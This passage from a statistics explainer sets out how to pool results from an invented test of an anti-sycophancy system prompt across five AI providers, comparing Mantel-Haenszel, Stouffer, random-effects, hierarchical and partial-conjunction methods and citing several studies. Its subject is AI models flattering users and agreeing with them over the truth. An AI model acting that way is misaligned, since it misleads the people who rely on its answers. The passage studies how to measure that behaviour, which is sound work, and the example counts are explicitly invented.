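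Using the effect sizes, not just their signs, also adds power. Suppose the prompt halves the observed baseline rate at every provider and the results are independent. A two-sided pooled test would detect the effect about 68% of the time, while a two-sided sign test with only five providers can never reach significance at the 5% level.

### Why not add up the counts?

The simplest way to pool the results is to add up the responses. Without the prompt, the five models together gave 31 sycophantic responses out of 250 (12.4%), and with it they gave 16 out of 250 (6.4%). Adding them up does little harm here because every provider contributed 50 responses to each arm, but it can be badly misleading when the arms are unequal.

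Suppose a prompt has no effect on sycophancy, so that with or without it, provider A's model is sycophantic in 24% of responses and provider E's in 2%. A's model answers 75 items without the prompt and 25 with it, giving 18 and 6 sycophantic responses. E's model answers 50 without and 150 with, giving 1 and 3. Adding the counts together gives 19 out of 125 (15.2%) without the prompt and 9 out of 175 (5.1%) with it, an apparent improvement with a p-value of 0.003. The combined rate falls only because the less sycophantic model supplied most of the responses with the prompt, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. This could happen in a real evaluation if one company's usage limits cut a run short.

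The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids the problem by comparing the two arms within each provider before combining anything. Let a and b be a provider's sycophantic and other responses with the prompt, c and d the same counts without it, and N the provider's total. The pooled odds ratio is:

OR = Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N)

For provider A, ad/N is 7 × 38/100 = 2.66 and bc/N is 43 × 12/100 = 5.16. Over all five providers, these terms sum to 6.5 and 14.0, so the pooled odds ratio is 6.5/14.0 = 0.46. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.89.

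The matching test compares the number of sycophantic responses in the arm with the prompt to the number expected if the prompt did nothing. Since the arms are equal in size, the expected number is half of each provider's total, or 23.5 altogether. The observed number is 16, which is 7.5 fewer, and the standard error is 3.2. That gives a z value of 2.35 and a two-sided p-value of 0.02. The p-value rises to 0.03 with a *continuity correction*, which subtracts half a response from the difference because counts can only change in whole numbers.

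### Why different methods disagree

Other methods give quite different answers for the same data:

| Method | Pooled estimate | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Odds ratio 0.46 | 0.02 (0.03 with correction) |
| Exact test on the total, keeping providers separate | – | 0.03 |
| Stouffer, from the approximate z values | – | 0.014 |
| Stouffer, from the exact p-values | – | 0.17 |
| Log odds ratios weighted by precision | Odds ratio 0.48 | 0.02 |
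| Percentage-point falls, plain average | 6.0 points | 0.02 |
| Percentage-point falls weighted by precision | 3.3 points | 0.04 |

Stouffer's method adds the providers' z values and divides the sum by the square root of the number of providers. Here the five z values sum to 5.50, so the combined z is 5.50/√5 = 2.46, and the p-value is 0.014. This p-value is lower than the Mantel-Haenszel one because Stouffer's method counts every provider equally, even though A's result is based on 19 sycophantic responses and E's on one. Weighting each z value to match the information behind it would give the Mantel-Haenszel z of 2.35.

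An evaluator might distrust those z values because the bell curve works so badly for provider E, and start instead from Fisher's exact one-sided p-values, which range from 0.15 for A to 0.50 for E. Converting these to z values and combining them in the same way gives a pooled p-value of 0.17, more than ten times the first one.

The exact p-values cause this gap because they are conservative when events are rare. A p-value includes the whole probability of the observed result, and that probability is large when few results are possible. Provider E's single response could only occur in one arm or the other, so its exact p-value had to be 0.5 or 1. A p-value of 0.5 converts to a z value of zero, and 1 converts to minus infinity, so E could not have contributed anything in the prompt's favour. The other four p-values are also somewhat too high, and Stouffer's method adds up the errors from all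 five.

An exact test on the total of 16 has this problem only once and gives a p-value of 0.03. Stouffer's method also gives about 0.03 if it uses *mid-p* values, a common remedy that counts only half the probability of each provider's observed result. Provider E's approximate z value of 1.00 gives a poor estimate of E's own p-value, but it causes much less error in a sum. If the prompt does nothing, E's z value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it has the mean of zero and standard deviation of one that Stouffer's formula requires.

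If the providers are independent, the best figure is 0.02 to 0.03, and 0.17 comes from combining p-values in the wrong form. An evaluator who tried all these methods after seeing the data could still pick whichever answer they liked. Efthimiou (2019), writing about rare events in medicine, recommends choosing the analysis in advance and then checking it against alternative methods. When the methods lead to different practical conclusions, he advises treating the result as a hypothesis to test further.

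### How the least informative provider can dominate

The last two rows of the table differ by almost a factor of two because they weight the five falls differently. The plain average is 6.0 percentage points. The precision-weighted average weights each fall by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so more precise results count for more. This weighting is normally sensible, but here it lowers the average to 3.3 points.

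| Provider | Fall in points | Standard error | Weight, percentage points | Weight, log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7.8 | 4% | 39% |
| B | 8 | 6.9 | 5% | 30% |
| C | 6 | 5.7 | 8% | 20% |
| D | 4 | 3.9 | 17% | 8% |
| E | 2 | 2.0 | 66% | 4% |

Provider E has the smallest standard error because its rates are close to zero, where p(1 − p) is tiny. Rates that low could hardly have fallen by much. On this scale, Provider E gets two thirds of the weight with one sycophantic response, while the provider with 19 gets 4%. The order of the weights reverses on the log odds scale, because precision there depends on the number of sycophantic responses.

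Both averages are calculated correctly. The plain average estimates how far sycophancy falls if each of these five models matters equally. The weighted average would be the better estimate if the true fall were the same number of percentage points for every model, but the prompt can't remove 6 points from a model that starts at 2%.

Medical researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. In the *Cochrane Handbook* chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against precision-weighted methods for rare events, since their standard errors rely on large samples. They also discourage pooling differences in percentage points, because ratios tend to be more consistent across studies and because, in simulations, the confidence intervals for differences were too wide when events were rare.

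When the event rate is below 1%, they favour Peto's method, which estimates the odds ratio from the gap between observed and expected counts, as long as the arms are similar in size and the effect isn't very large. Above 1%, the methods that did best in simulations were the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio without corrections for zeros, logistic regression, and an exact method. Most of the invented rates are above 1%, and the three methods give similar results for them. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for each provider gives almost the same odds ratio as Mantel-Haenszel.

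The corrections for zeros matter because many formulas divide by the count in each cell. Software often avoids dividing by zero by adding 0.5 to every cell of the affected provider, as the log odds calculation in the table does for provider E. Deeks and colleagues warn that this usually biases that study's estimate towards no difference. If E's one sycophantic response had also been acceptable, E would have had no cases in either arm and would have dropped out of the pooled odds ratio, because two zeros are compatible with any ratio.

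They also suggest pooling on a ratio scale and then converting the result to percentage points for a stated baseline. This is more useful than a single average of 3.3 or 6.0 points, but it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every baseline.

### What correlation does to the pooled result

Every p-value so far treats the five providers as independent. If the errors of every pair of providers have a correlation of ρ instead, Stouffer's z becomes:

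z = Σz<sub>j</sub> / √(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Here k is the number of providers. The extra term is the design effect again.

| Correlation between providers' errors | Stouffer z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.16 |

The result stops being significant when the correlation reaches about 0.14. This is a serious weakness because the correlations researchers have measured between different models' errors on other tasks were mostly well above that.

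An evaluator who has the individual responses can also apply the re-splitting method described earlier to the pooled total. Instead of counting unanimous falls, the evaluator counts how often the two random halves differ by at least 15 sycophantic responses. That share is the two-sided p-value, whatever the correlation is. For data like these, this is probably the most trustworthy test of whether the prompt had any effect. Like every method in this section, it can't detect a shared bias.

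### One common effect, or a different one for each provider?

The pooled odds ratio of 0.46 has a simple interpretation if the prompt has the same effect on every model. This is the *common-effect* model, also called the fixed-effect model. A *random-effects* model assumes that each provider has its own true effect and that these effects vary around an average:

y<sub>j</sub> = μ + u<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>j</sub>

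Here y<sub>j</sub> is the estimated log odds ratio for provider j, μ is the average effect, u<sub>j</sub> is the difference between provider j's true effect and that average, and e<sub>j</sub> is sampling error. The standard deviation of the u<sub>j</sub>, called τ (tau), measures heterogeneity. If τ were 0.5 and the average odds ratio were one half, the prompt would increase sycophancy at about 8% of providers.

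Each provider's weight is now 1/(v<sub>j</sub> + τ²), where v<sub>j</sub> is the squared standard error of that provider's estimate. A larger τ makes the weights more equal and the interval wider. With τ fixed at 0.5, the invented data give an average odds ratio of 0.46 and an interval from 0.21 to 1.05. The interval now includes 1, the odds ratio for a prompt that has no effect.

The evaluator has to estimate τ, but results from a handful of providers give very little information about it. The usual estimate compares the spread of the results with the spread that sampling error alone would produce, and sets τ to zero if the observed spread is no larger. The next table shows how unreliable this estimate is. The second column assumes that the results are equally precise and that real differences between providers account for half of their variance. The third makes the much more generous assumption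 that the evaluator has tested enough items to know each provider's true effect exactly.

| Providers | Chance of estimating τ as zero when half the variance is real | 95% interval for τ if every true effect were known, as a multiple of the observed spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 6 | 22% | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Even perfect knowledge of five providers would leave τ uncertain by a factor of nearly five, and more items can't help with that.

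In the invented data, the five odds ratios are closer together than chance alone would usually make them, so the estimate of τ is zero and the random-effects analysis is identical to the common-effect one. This doesn't justify calling the prompt's effect "homogeneous across providers". If τ were really 0.5, an evaluation with these standard errors would still estimate it as zero roughly 40% of the time, and the standard test for heterogeneity would be significant only about 15% of the time.

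Deeks and colleagues warn that a non-significant heterogeneity test is not evidence of homogeneity, and that the test should never decide which statistical model to use. For sparse data, they first ask whether there is any sign of an effect, then consider heterogeneity. That order suits the claim that the prompt does something in the tested models, because a Mantel-Haenszel test can support that claim without assuming equal effects. A claim about providers in general depends on the size of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, so heterogeneity can't be secondary there.

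### Two ways to allow for an uncertain τ

The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, named after two statisticians, changes the interval around the average effect in two ways. It calculates the standard error from how much the providers' results actually differ:

SE² = Σw<sub>j</sub>(y<sub>j</sub> − μ̂)² / ((k − 1)Σw<sub>j</sub>)

It also replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution that has k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of providers. The t distribution has thicker tails, so with five providers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

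The adjustment usually widens the interval, but with the invented data it shrinks the interval for the odds ratio from 0.25–0.90 to 0.39–0.58. This happens because the five odds ratios are so similar that the formula gives a very small standard error, which makes five individually inconclusive tests look very precise when pooled. A common safeguard is to keep the standard error from falling below the unadjusted one. With that rule, the interval is 0.19 to 1.18 and the p-value is about 0.09. An evaluator who uses the adjustment on a few similar results should therefore check whether the software applies this safeguard.

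The other approach is Bayesian and uses *weakly informative priors*, which rule out absurd values but otherwise have little influence on the result. *Random-effects meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* proposes a normal prior for the average log odds ratio, with mean zero and standard deviation 2.82. This gives a 95% prior probability that the odds ratio lies between 1/250 and 250, and is consistent with the effects found in 37,773 medical meta-analyses. The paper combines this prior with a model of the raw counts, so a count of zero needs no correction.

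A prior for τ matters much more here. A common choice is a *half-normal* distribution, the positive half of a bell curve, whose scale sets how much heterogeneity the evaluator considers plausible. The table uses the prior above for the average effect and three scales for τ. (These are approximate calculations from the providers' log odds ratios, and they assume independent errors.)

| Scale of the half-normal prior for τ | 95% of the prior lies below | 95% interval for the average odds ratio |
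|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.23 to 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.21 to 1.06 |

Whether the interval excludes 1 depends on the prior for τ, because five small tests can't determine τ. A scale of 0.5 seems reasonable for a prompt, since it allows for large differences between providers without treating enormous ones as likely. But another evaluator could defend a different value, so the fairest report would give results for several.

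### A model of the individual responses

All the methods so far start from each provider's totals. A *hierarchical logistic model* uses every response instead, so it can also account for the items. For provider j's model answering item i, it can take this form:

log odds of sycophancy = α<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + (β + u<sub>j</sub>)x

- x is 1 with the prompt and 0 without it.
- α<sub>j</sub> is provider j's own baseline.
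- b<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly item i provokes sycophancy in all the models.
- β is the average effect of the prompt, in log odds.
- u<sub>j</sub> is how much provider j's effect differs from that average.

The b<sub>i</sub> come from one bell curve and the u<sub>j</sub> from another, both with a mean of zero. The model estimates the standard deviation of each curve, and τ is the standard deviation of the u<sub>j</sub> curve.

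The item effects account for much of the correlation between providers. If one half of the items happens to be more provocative, the hierarchical model can attribute the difference to b<sub>i</sub> instead of counting it five times as evidence about the prompt. This works only if the items affect the providers' models in roughly the same way. If both arms use the same items, the evaluator can also let the prompt's effect vary from item to item by adding a second item term, multiplied by x.

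NIST compared models of this general kind with simpler averages on real and simulated benchmark data. A well-specified model gave similar accuracy estimates and used the data more efficiently to estimate their uncertainty. It also needed more assumptions, some of which can be checked.

### What partial pooling does

A hierarchical model also produces an estimate for each provider. Analysing every provider alone would mean *no pooling*, and assuming one shared effect would mean *complete pooling*. Hierarchical models use *partial pooling*, in which each provider's estimate moves towards the average by an amount that depends on how little data it has. For a known τ and a log odds ratio with squared standard error v<sub>j</sub>, the share of the estimate that comes from the average is:

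v<sub>j</sub> / (v<sub>j</sub> + τ²)

With τ at 0.5, this share is 52% for provider A and 92% for provider E. A's odds ratio moves slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49, while E's moves further, from 0.33 (after adding 0.5 to each cell) to 0.45. This movement is called *shrinkage*, and it protects the evaluator from relying too heavily on an extreme result based on one response.

But shrinkage can also make a provider's result look better supported than it is. If every pair of rates is equally plausible beforehand, provider E's own data give a 75% probability that the prompt reduces its model's sycophancy. Partial pooling with τ at 0.5 raises this to about 90%. The increase comes entirely from the other four providers' data and the assumption that E resembles them.

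*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper about ending evaluations early, uses a hierarchical model to settle comparisons that were inconclusive on their own. This is legitimate if the comparisons are alike, but when the claim is that a prompt works at every provider, assuming they are alike comes close to assuming the conclusion. An evaluator should report the unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones so that readers can see how much each provider contributed.

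### The missing random slope

Many published analyses include a term for differences in baseline between models (a *random intercept*) but leave out u<sub>j</sub>, the term for differences in the intervention's effect (a *random slope*). These analyses let each model start from a different rate but assume that the intervention changes the log odds by the same amount in all of them, so they can't test whether the effect varies.

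*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) pooled results from six models. Each model was given pairs of words and asked whether the second word had come from the user or from the model itself. In one format the model did all the steps in a single reply, and in the other it took one step per turn. One outcome was how often a model failed to repeat a word it had just received. The main analysis gave each model its own fixed baseline. In a check that used a random intercept for each model, the stepwise format reduced the odds of this error to 0.17 times those in the single-reply format (95% interval 0.12 to 0.23).

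The error became more common in one of the six models, although the result looks like a precise finding about models in general. Gemma 3 27B made no such errors in the single-reply format but made them on 21 of 144 trials (14.6%) in the stepwise format. If the format had no effect on this model and the trials were independent, the chance of all 21 errors falling in the same format would be less than one in a million. On the study's main outcome, whether the model identified the source correctly, the stepwise format improved three models, left one at its ceiling and made two worse.

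Ranjan and colleagues report these differences and limit their conclusions to the six models, which come from only two families, Gemma and Llama. They also warn that six models give an imprecise estimate of how much baselines vary. They describe the random-intercept version as more conservative because it treats the six models as a sample from a wider population, but it does so only for the baselines. The narrow interval around 0.17 therefore leaves out uncertainty about how the effect itself would differ in other models.

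This omission can easily produce false positives. Suppose an intervention has no effect on average, but its true effects vary between models with a standard deviation twice as large as each result's standard error. An analysis that ignores this variation will find a significant average effect about 38% of the time. Collecting more responses per model makes the problem worse, since it shrinks the standard errors but not the variation between models.

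*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models do better in some languages than in others, included a random slope, which let the effect of the number of pieces into which a model splits each word differ between seven models from four providers. On reasoning tasks, the combination of model and benchmark explained 46.3% of the variance in scores, more than overall differences between models did. Effects that depend on the model can thus be large, though a slope estimated from seven models has the same weakness as any other τ.

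### HiBayES

Evaluators can fit such models with existing software. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations. The user writes down a model and its priors, checks that the priors imply plausible data, and runs a simulation that draws thousands of values from the resulting distribution. The user can then check whether the simulation has converged and compare the model's predictive accuracy with that of alternatives.

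The paper's examples show how a hierarchical estimate helps with uneven data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two accuracies.

In an example closer to testing a prompt on several providers, Luettgau and colleagues measured how the amount of reasoning affects success on 165 tasks for AI agents, letting the effect differ by model and by task difficulty. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, which an ordinary logistic model fits poorly, so they gave each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. Sycophancy items may well follow the same pattern, with some provoking sycophancy nearly every time and most never provoking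 it.

Their evidence that the framework measures uncertainty better is less convincing. They observe that conventional standard errors are narrower than their 95% intervals, but a 95% interval should extend about two standard errors on each side. For the coding questions, the ordinary formula gives a 95% interval of 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. With more than a thousand questions per domain, the two approaches hardly differ. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides stronger support. Its hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters of responses.

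Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Evaluators of small tests should avoid this rule. A model tested on very few items has a wide interval that could easily contain another model's narrow one, so the two can count as equivalent merely because data is lacking. A margin chosen in advance, as in an equivalence test, doesn't have this flaw.

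Anyone adapting the published examples to a prompt should also check the priors, because several examples use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for differences between groups. Using that prior for τ would mean assuming from the start, with near certainty, that the prompt works about equally well across providers. Thousands of answers per group can outweigh this assumption, but five providers and 47 sycophantic responses can't, so the apparent agreement between providers would come largely from the prior.

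## Does it work in every provider, in most, or in one not yet tested?

The pooled p-value of 0.02 is evidence only against the hypothesis that the prompt does nothing at any of the five providers. An effect at a single provider can be enough to reject that hypothesis. Suppose provider A's count of sycophantic responses had fallen from 20 to 5 with the prompt, while the counts at the other four providers were the same in both arms (9, 6, 3 and 1). The Mantel-Haenszel test would still give a p-value of 0.04.

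Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, give a more extreme case in which one study out of five has a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the other four have p-values between 0.4 and 0.7. Stouffer's method ranks this as stronger evidence than five studies with p-values of 10⁻⁶ or below, even though a fault in the one study might have produced its result.

A significant pooled result doesn't show that a prompt works at every provider tested, or even at most of them. It also doesn't show what the prompt will do at one that hasn't been tested.

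### At how many providers, at least?

The *partial conjunction test*, which Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008, checks whether an effect exists in at least r of n cases. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses it to estimate the number of datasets on which one algorithm beats another. The same test can be applied to providers instead of datasets.

To test whether the prompt works at r or more providers, the evaluator discards the r − 1 smallest p-values and pools the rest. The worst case for the test is a prompt with enormous effects at r − 1 providers and none at the others. Discarding removes those r − 1 providers, and the remaining results behave like those of a useless prompt. If the pooled results are still significant, the prompt probably works at r or more providers.

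To test whether the invented prompt works at two or more providers, the evaluator discards provider A. The approximate z values of the other four sum to 4.23. Dividing by √4 gives 2.11, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.017. The next table shows the results of this calculation for each possible claim, along with the results from two exact methods.

| Claim: the prompt works at | Stouffer, approximate z values | Stouffer, Fisher's exact p-values | Exact test on the total |
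|---|---|---|---|
| at least one provider | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| at least two | 0.017 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| at least three | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| at least four | 0.076 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| all five | 0.157 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An evaluator using the approximate z values could claim that the prompt works at three or more providers, but Fisher's p-values fall far short of supporting even "at least two". Both columns use the same counts, so the conclusion depends on how the evaluator treats the providers near the floor.

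Fisher's p-values are too conservative here because, as explained earlier, Stouffer's method compounds the conservatism of each one. Wang and Owen's generalised version of the test can avoid this because it allows any valid pooling method, as long as the evaluator tries leaving out every possible set of r − 1 providers and keeps the largest p-value. The last column shows the results of this approach using an exact test on the total number of sycophantic responses. They support "at least two" but not "at least three", which would rest on the 14 sycophantic responses from providers C, D and E.

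The highest number with a p-value of 0.05 or less is a 95% lower bound on how many of the tested providers the prompt works at, and it needs no correction for having tried several numbers. It doesn't show which providers those are. The p-values in the table assume independent errors. Calculated from the approximate z values, "at least three" stops being significant when the correlation between errors reaches about 0.08, and "at least two" when it reaches about 0.22.

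For the claim about all five, the test uses only the weakest result. More items at provider A can't help, because A's result is no longer used. Wang and Owen give a stranger example, in which three of five studies have p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other two have 0.049 and 0.8. For the claim "at least four", the test counts this as weaker evidence than five studies that all have p-values of 0.048. They explain that the test measures how many effects are real, not how large they are.

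A claim about every provider is therefore hard to establish even when it is true. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) simulated effects that were real in all four studies, and the test had the least power for the claim that all four were real. If the tests at five providers are independent and each has 90% power, all five results will be significant only 59% of the time. In the invented data, provider E had too few sycophantic responses for its result to reach significance.

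### What share of providers?

Partial conjunction covers only the tested providers. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) propose a way to estimate how common an effect is in the population a sample came from. They wrote for psychologists and neuroscientists, who test individual people, but *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method also applies to models such as neural networks.

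The researcher tests each unit separately and counts the significant results. If α is the false-positive rate and γ is the share of the population that would give a true positive, the expected share of significant results is:

(1 − γ)α + γ

Setting this equal to k significant results out of n and solving for γ gives the estimate:

γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

In the invented data k is zero, so the formula gives a slightly negative number, which we round up to zero. If every value of γ was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 95% probability that γ is below 39%.

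γ is the share of providers that would give a true positive *in a test of this size*, so it excludes real effects that the test misses. A low estimate is therefore not strong evidence that the prompt fails at most providers. If the prompt halved sycophancy at every provider and each test had 18% power, the estimate would settle at about 14%, however many providers the evaluator tested. For this reason, Ince and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on how common the effect is, and they require enough data to detect the effect in each individual. In their simulations, the estimate depended more on the number of trials per person than on the number of people.

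If a much larger evaluation found a significant fall at all five providers, the same calculation would put γ above 59% with 95% probability. Provided the five are like a random sample of providers, this would support the claim that the intervention works in most providers, but not in nearly all. To put γ above 90% with the same probability, the evaluator would need a significant fall at every one of about 30 providers.

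If no effect existed in anyone, the probability of two or more significant results out of five would be 0.023. Ince and colleagues give it as 0.0012, which is the binomial probability of *three* or more, and conclude that two out of five is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.008 from a test of the average. The corrected figure makes it weaker evidence, and an evaluator with five providers should use that figure.

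The method also counts effects in both directions unless the evaluator restricts it to one. In one simulation, the average effect was zero, but 32 of 50 people had individually significant effects, some positive and some negative, and the estimated prevalence was 62%. A similar estimate for a prompt could describe an intervention that backfires as often as it helps, so the evaluator should count only significant falls.

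### Could the prompt backfire somewhere?

Medical statisticians call it a *quantitative interaction* when an effect differs in size between groups, and a *qualitative interaction* when it differs in direction. A prompt would show a qualitative interaction if it reduced sycophancy in some providers' models and increased it in others.

The usual test for this comes from Gail and Simon (1985). Its null hypothesis is that no two true effects have opposite signs. The evaluator squares each provider's z value, adds the squares separately for falls and rises, and takes the smaller sum. With five providers, this sum must exceed about 6.5 to be significant at the 5% level. With two groups, the test rejects the null hypothesis only when the two estimates point in opposite directions and both are significant (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020, *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications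 to Precision Medicine*).

The invented data contain no rises, so the smaller sum is zero and the test finds no evidence that the prompt's effect changes direction between providers. It had little chance of finding any, because it requires good evidence in both directions and the falls are too weak. Even if provider C's model had become sycophantic on all 50 items with the prompt, up from 6 without it, the squares for the four remaining falls would add up to only about 5.0, giving a p-value of about 0.10.

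Even a large study can fail to confirm an apparent reversal. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, reanalysed a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery, with 1,000 patients in the analysis by sex. Among men, 69% of those who were cooled had good outcomes, compared with 57% of those who were not. Among women, the rates were 64% with cooling and 66% without. An ordinary test showed that the effect differed between the sexes (p = 0.03), but the Gail-Simon test did not detect a reversal (p > 0.2).

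Bayman and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, in which the probability of a reversal rose from 16% before the data to 64% after. But when they counted only benefits and harms of about 10 percentage points or more, the probability was effectively zero. Cooling might have harmed women slightly, but the data ruled out a harm as large as 10 points. An evaluator worried about a prompt should likewise decide how large a rise would matter before looking for one.

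The methods review *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the common tests for reversal as "biased and not very powerful". For the invented prompt, the 95% intervals at providers A, B and C each include a rise of about 5 points. These intervals are a more useful warning than a non-significant test because they show how much harm the data can't rule out.

An evaluator may also want to claim that a prompt works at one provider and does nothing at another. Hudson and Shojaie argue that no satisfactory test of this exists, because no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. They instead test whether one effect is larger than the other by more than a chosen factor. For example, an evaluator might test whether a prompt's effect is at least five times as large on A's model as on B's. The invented evaluation is far too small to show that either.

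### What to expect from a sixth provider

A *prediction interval* gives a range for the true effect at a new provider. It has to cover the uncertainty about the average and the spread of true effects around that average:

average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution, usually with degrees of freedom equal to the number of providers minus two.

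In the invented data the average fall is 6 points. If the true falls vary between providers with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average is 2.9 points. The square root of 2.9² + 3² is 4.17, and multiplying it by 3.18, the t value for three degrees of freedom, gives 13.3. The 95% prediction interval for the true fall in an untested provider is therefore 6 ± 13.3 points, or from about 7 points worse to 19 points better.

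Assuming the same spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points. An evaluator could therefore report a statistically significant average fall even though the prompt might backfire at the next provider. Under the assumptions behind the prediction interval, the chance of that is about one in eight.

The large multiplier is meant to account for the uncertainty in estimating τ from few providers. If the evaluator knew that τ was 3 points, a multiplier of 1.96 would be enough, and the interval would narrow to a range from 2 points worse to 14 points better. Testing unlimited items at the same five providers would narrow it further, but it would still run from just below zero to about 12 points better.

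Odds ratios work better for models with low baselines. With τ at 0.5 on the log odds scale, the same calculation gives a prediction interval for the odds ratio from 0.06 to 3.7. For a new provider with a baseline of 12%, the sycophancy rate with the prompt could be anywhere from under 1% to about 33%, which is too wide a range to predict much.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Researchers commit the *fixed-effect fallacy* when they test one selection of things and then generalise as if any other selection would have given the same result. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) takes the idea from Clark (1973) and also cites Yarkoni (2022). Clark illustrated it with a thought experiment by Coleman (1964).

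Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that people spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are correct for the words tested, and testing more people would only confirm them. But neither experimenter can draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general from an analysis that allows for variation between people but not between words.

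Ball and colleagues found the same problem in claims about GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 fruits and ran each version of the task 500 times. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when a reworded question came after it. With the original wording but a different pair of words in the list, accuracy was 29.6%. The usual margin of error for the 48.2% is about 4 points, but Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is only a lower bound because it covers only the random choice of lists. This argument doesn't depend on how well GPT-4, now an old model, counts.

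The invented evaluation used one wording of the prompt, one set of items and five providers. Someone who concludes from it that "telling models not to be sycophantic works" is generalising to other wordings, items and providers. The prediction interval allows for variation between providers, but a different wording of the same instruction might have a different effect.

The effect of a prompt's wording can depend on the model. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gave six models 58 similar prompts asking them to score the quality of 2,780 research articles from their titles and abstracts. It measured a prompt's strength by the correlation between a model's scores and a human expert's, then checked whether the prompts that were strong in one model were also strong in another.

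Prompt strengths were mostly not consistent across the six models. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.68 to 0.52, with an average of about 0.14. Of the 15 pairs, 11 were positively correlated and 4 negatively. The lowest correlation was between Google's Gemma 3 and a small ChatGPT model. Telling the model to base its score on the title and abstract was associated with poor results in Gemma 3 and the best results in the ChatGPT model. Allowing fractional scores tended to help Gemma 3 and hurt the ChatGPT model.

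The highest correlation, 0.52, was between Qwen3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek made that version by training an older Qwen model on R1's outputs, so the two models don't really come from separate providers.

Some of the weak correlations probably reflect noise. All 58 prompts worked about equally well in Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, so there was little real difference between prompts to predict. The prompts were also variations on fewer than 20 templates, often with only the verb changed, so they amount to far fewer than 58 independent tests. Neither point easily explains a correlation as strong as −0.68.

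The task was scoring articles, so the study can't show how well an anti-sycophancy prompt transfers. Every prompt gave scores that correlated positively with the expert's in every model, but the ranking of the prompts was not consistent across models. An evaluator who picks the best of several wordings on provider A's model therefore has little reason to expect it to be the best on provider B's, even if all the wordings help somewhat.

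### Is there a population of providers at all?

Prevalence estimates and prediction intervals treat the tested providers as a sample from a population. A critic can object that no such population exists, because only a few companies train leading models and evaluators choose among them by convenience and cost. The companies also replace their models every few months, so provider A's models next year may be as unfamiliar as a sixth provider's are today. In the PARROT data, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 differed more than many pairs of models from different companies did.

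One reply is that these methods need *exchangeability* rather than random sampling. Exchangeability means that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular provider to respond differently from the rest. Bayman and colleagues make this assumption about the medical centres in a trial, although such centres aren't chosen at random. They also cite Dixon and Simon's sensible earlier advice to exclude from the assumption any group that was of special interest beforehand. If a sixth company trains its models to resist system prompts, or has already trained sycophancy out of them, results from the other five are a poor guide to how its models will respond.

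Evaluators seldom know enough about how companies train their models to judge whether those companies are exchangeable, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the prediction interval indicates. This lack of knowledge doesn't justify a narrower interval or a confident claim about new providers. As Ince and colleagues note, any inference from a sample to a population needs a model of that population.

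The small number of providers can also make the problem easier. If only eight companies matter to the evaluator and five have been tested, testing the other three is better than predicting their results from a formula. That would settle the question for the current versions of all eight. The results may still not hold after an update, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test when a new version comes out. An evaluator who rejects the idea of a population altogether should name the models and versions tested and make no claim about any others.

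## What have tests of anti-sycophancy prompts on several providers found?

At least five studies have tested anti-sycophancy prompts on models from more than one provider. Because they collected more responses than the invented evaluation did, many of their results are statistically significant on their own. How much we can learn from them about other providers depends mostly on whether the researchers estimated the prompt's effect separately for each model.

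### Average effects across models

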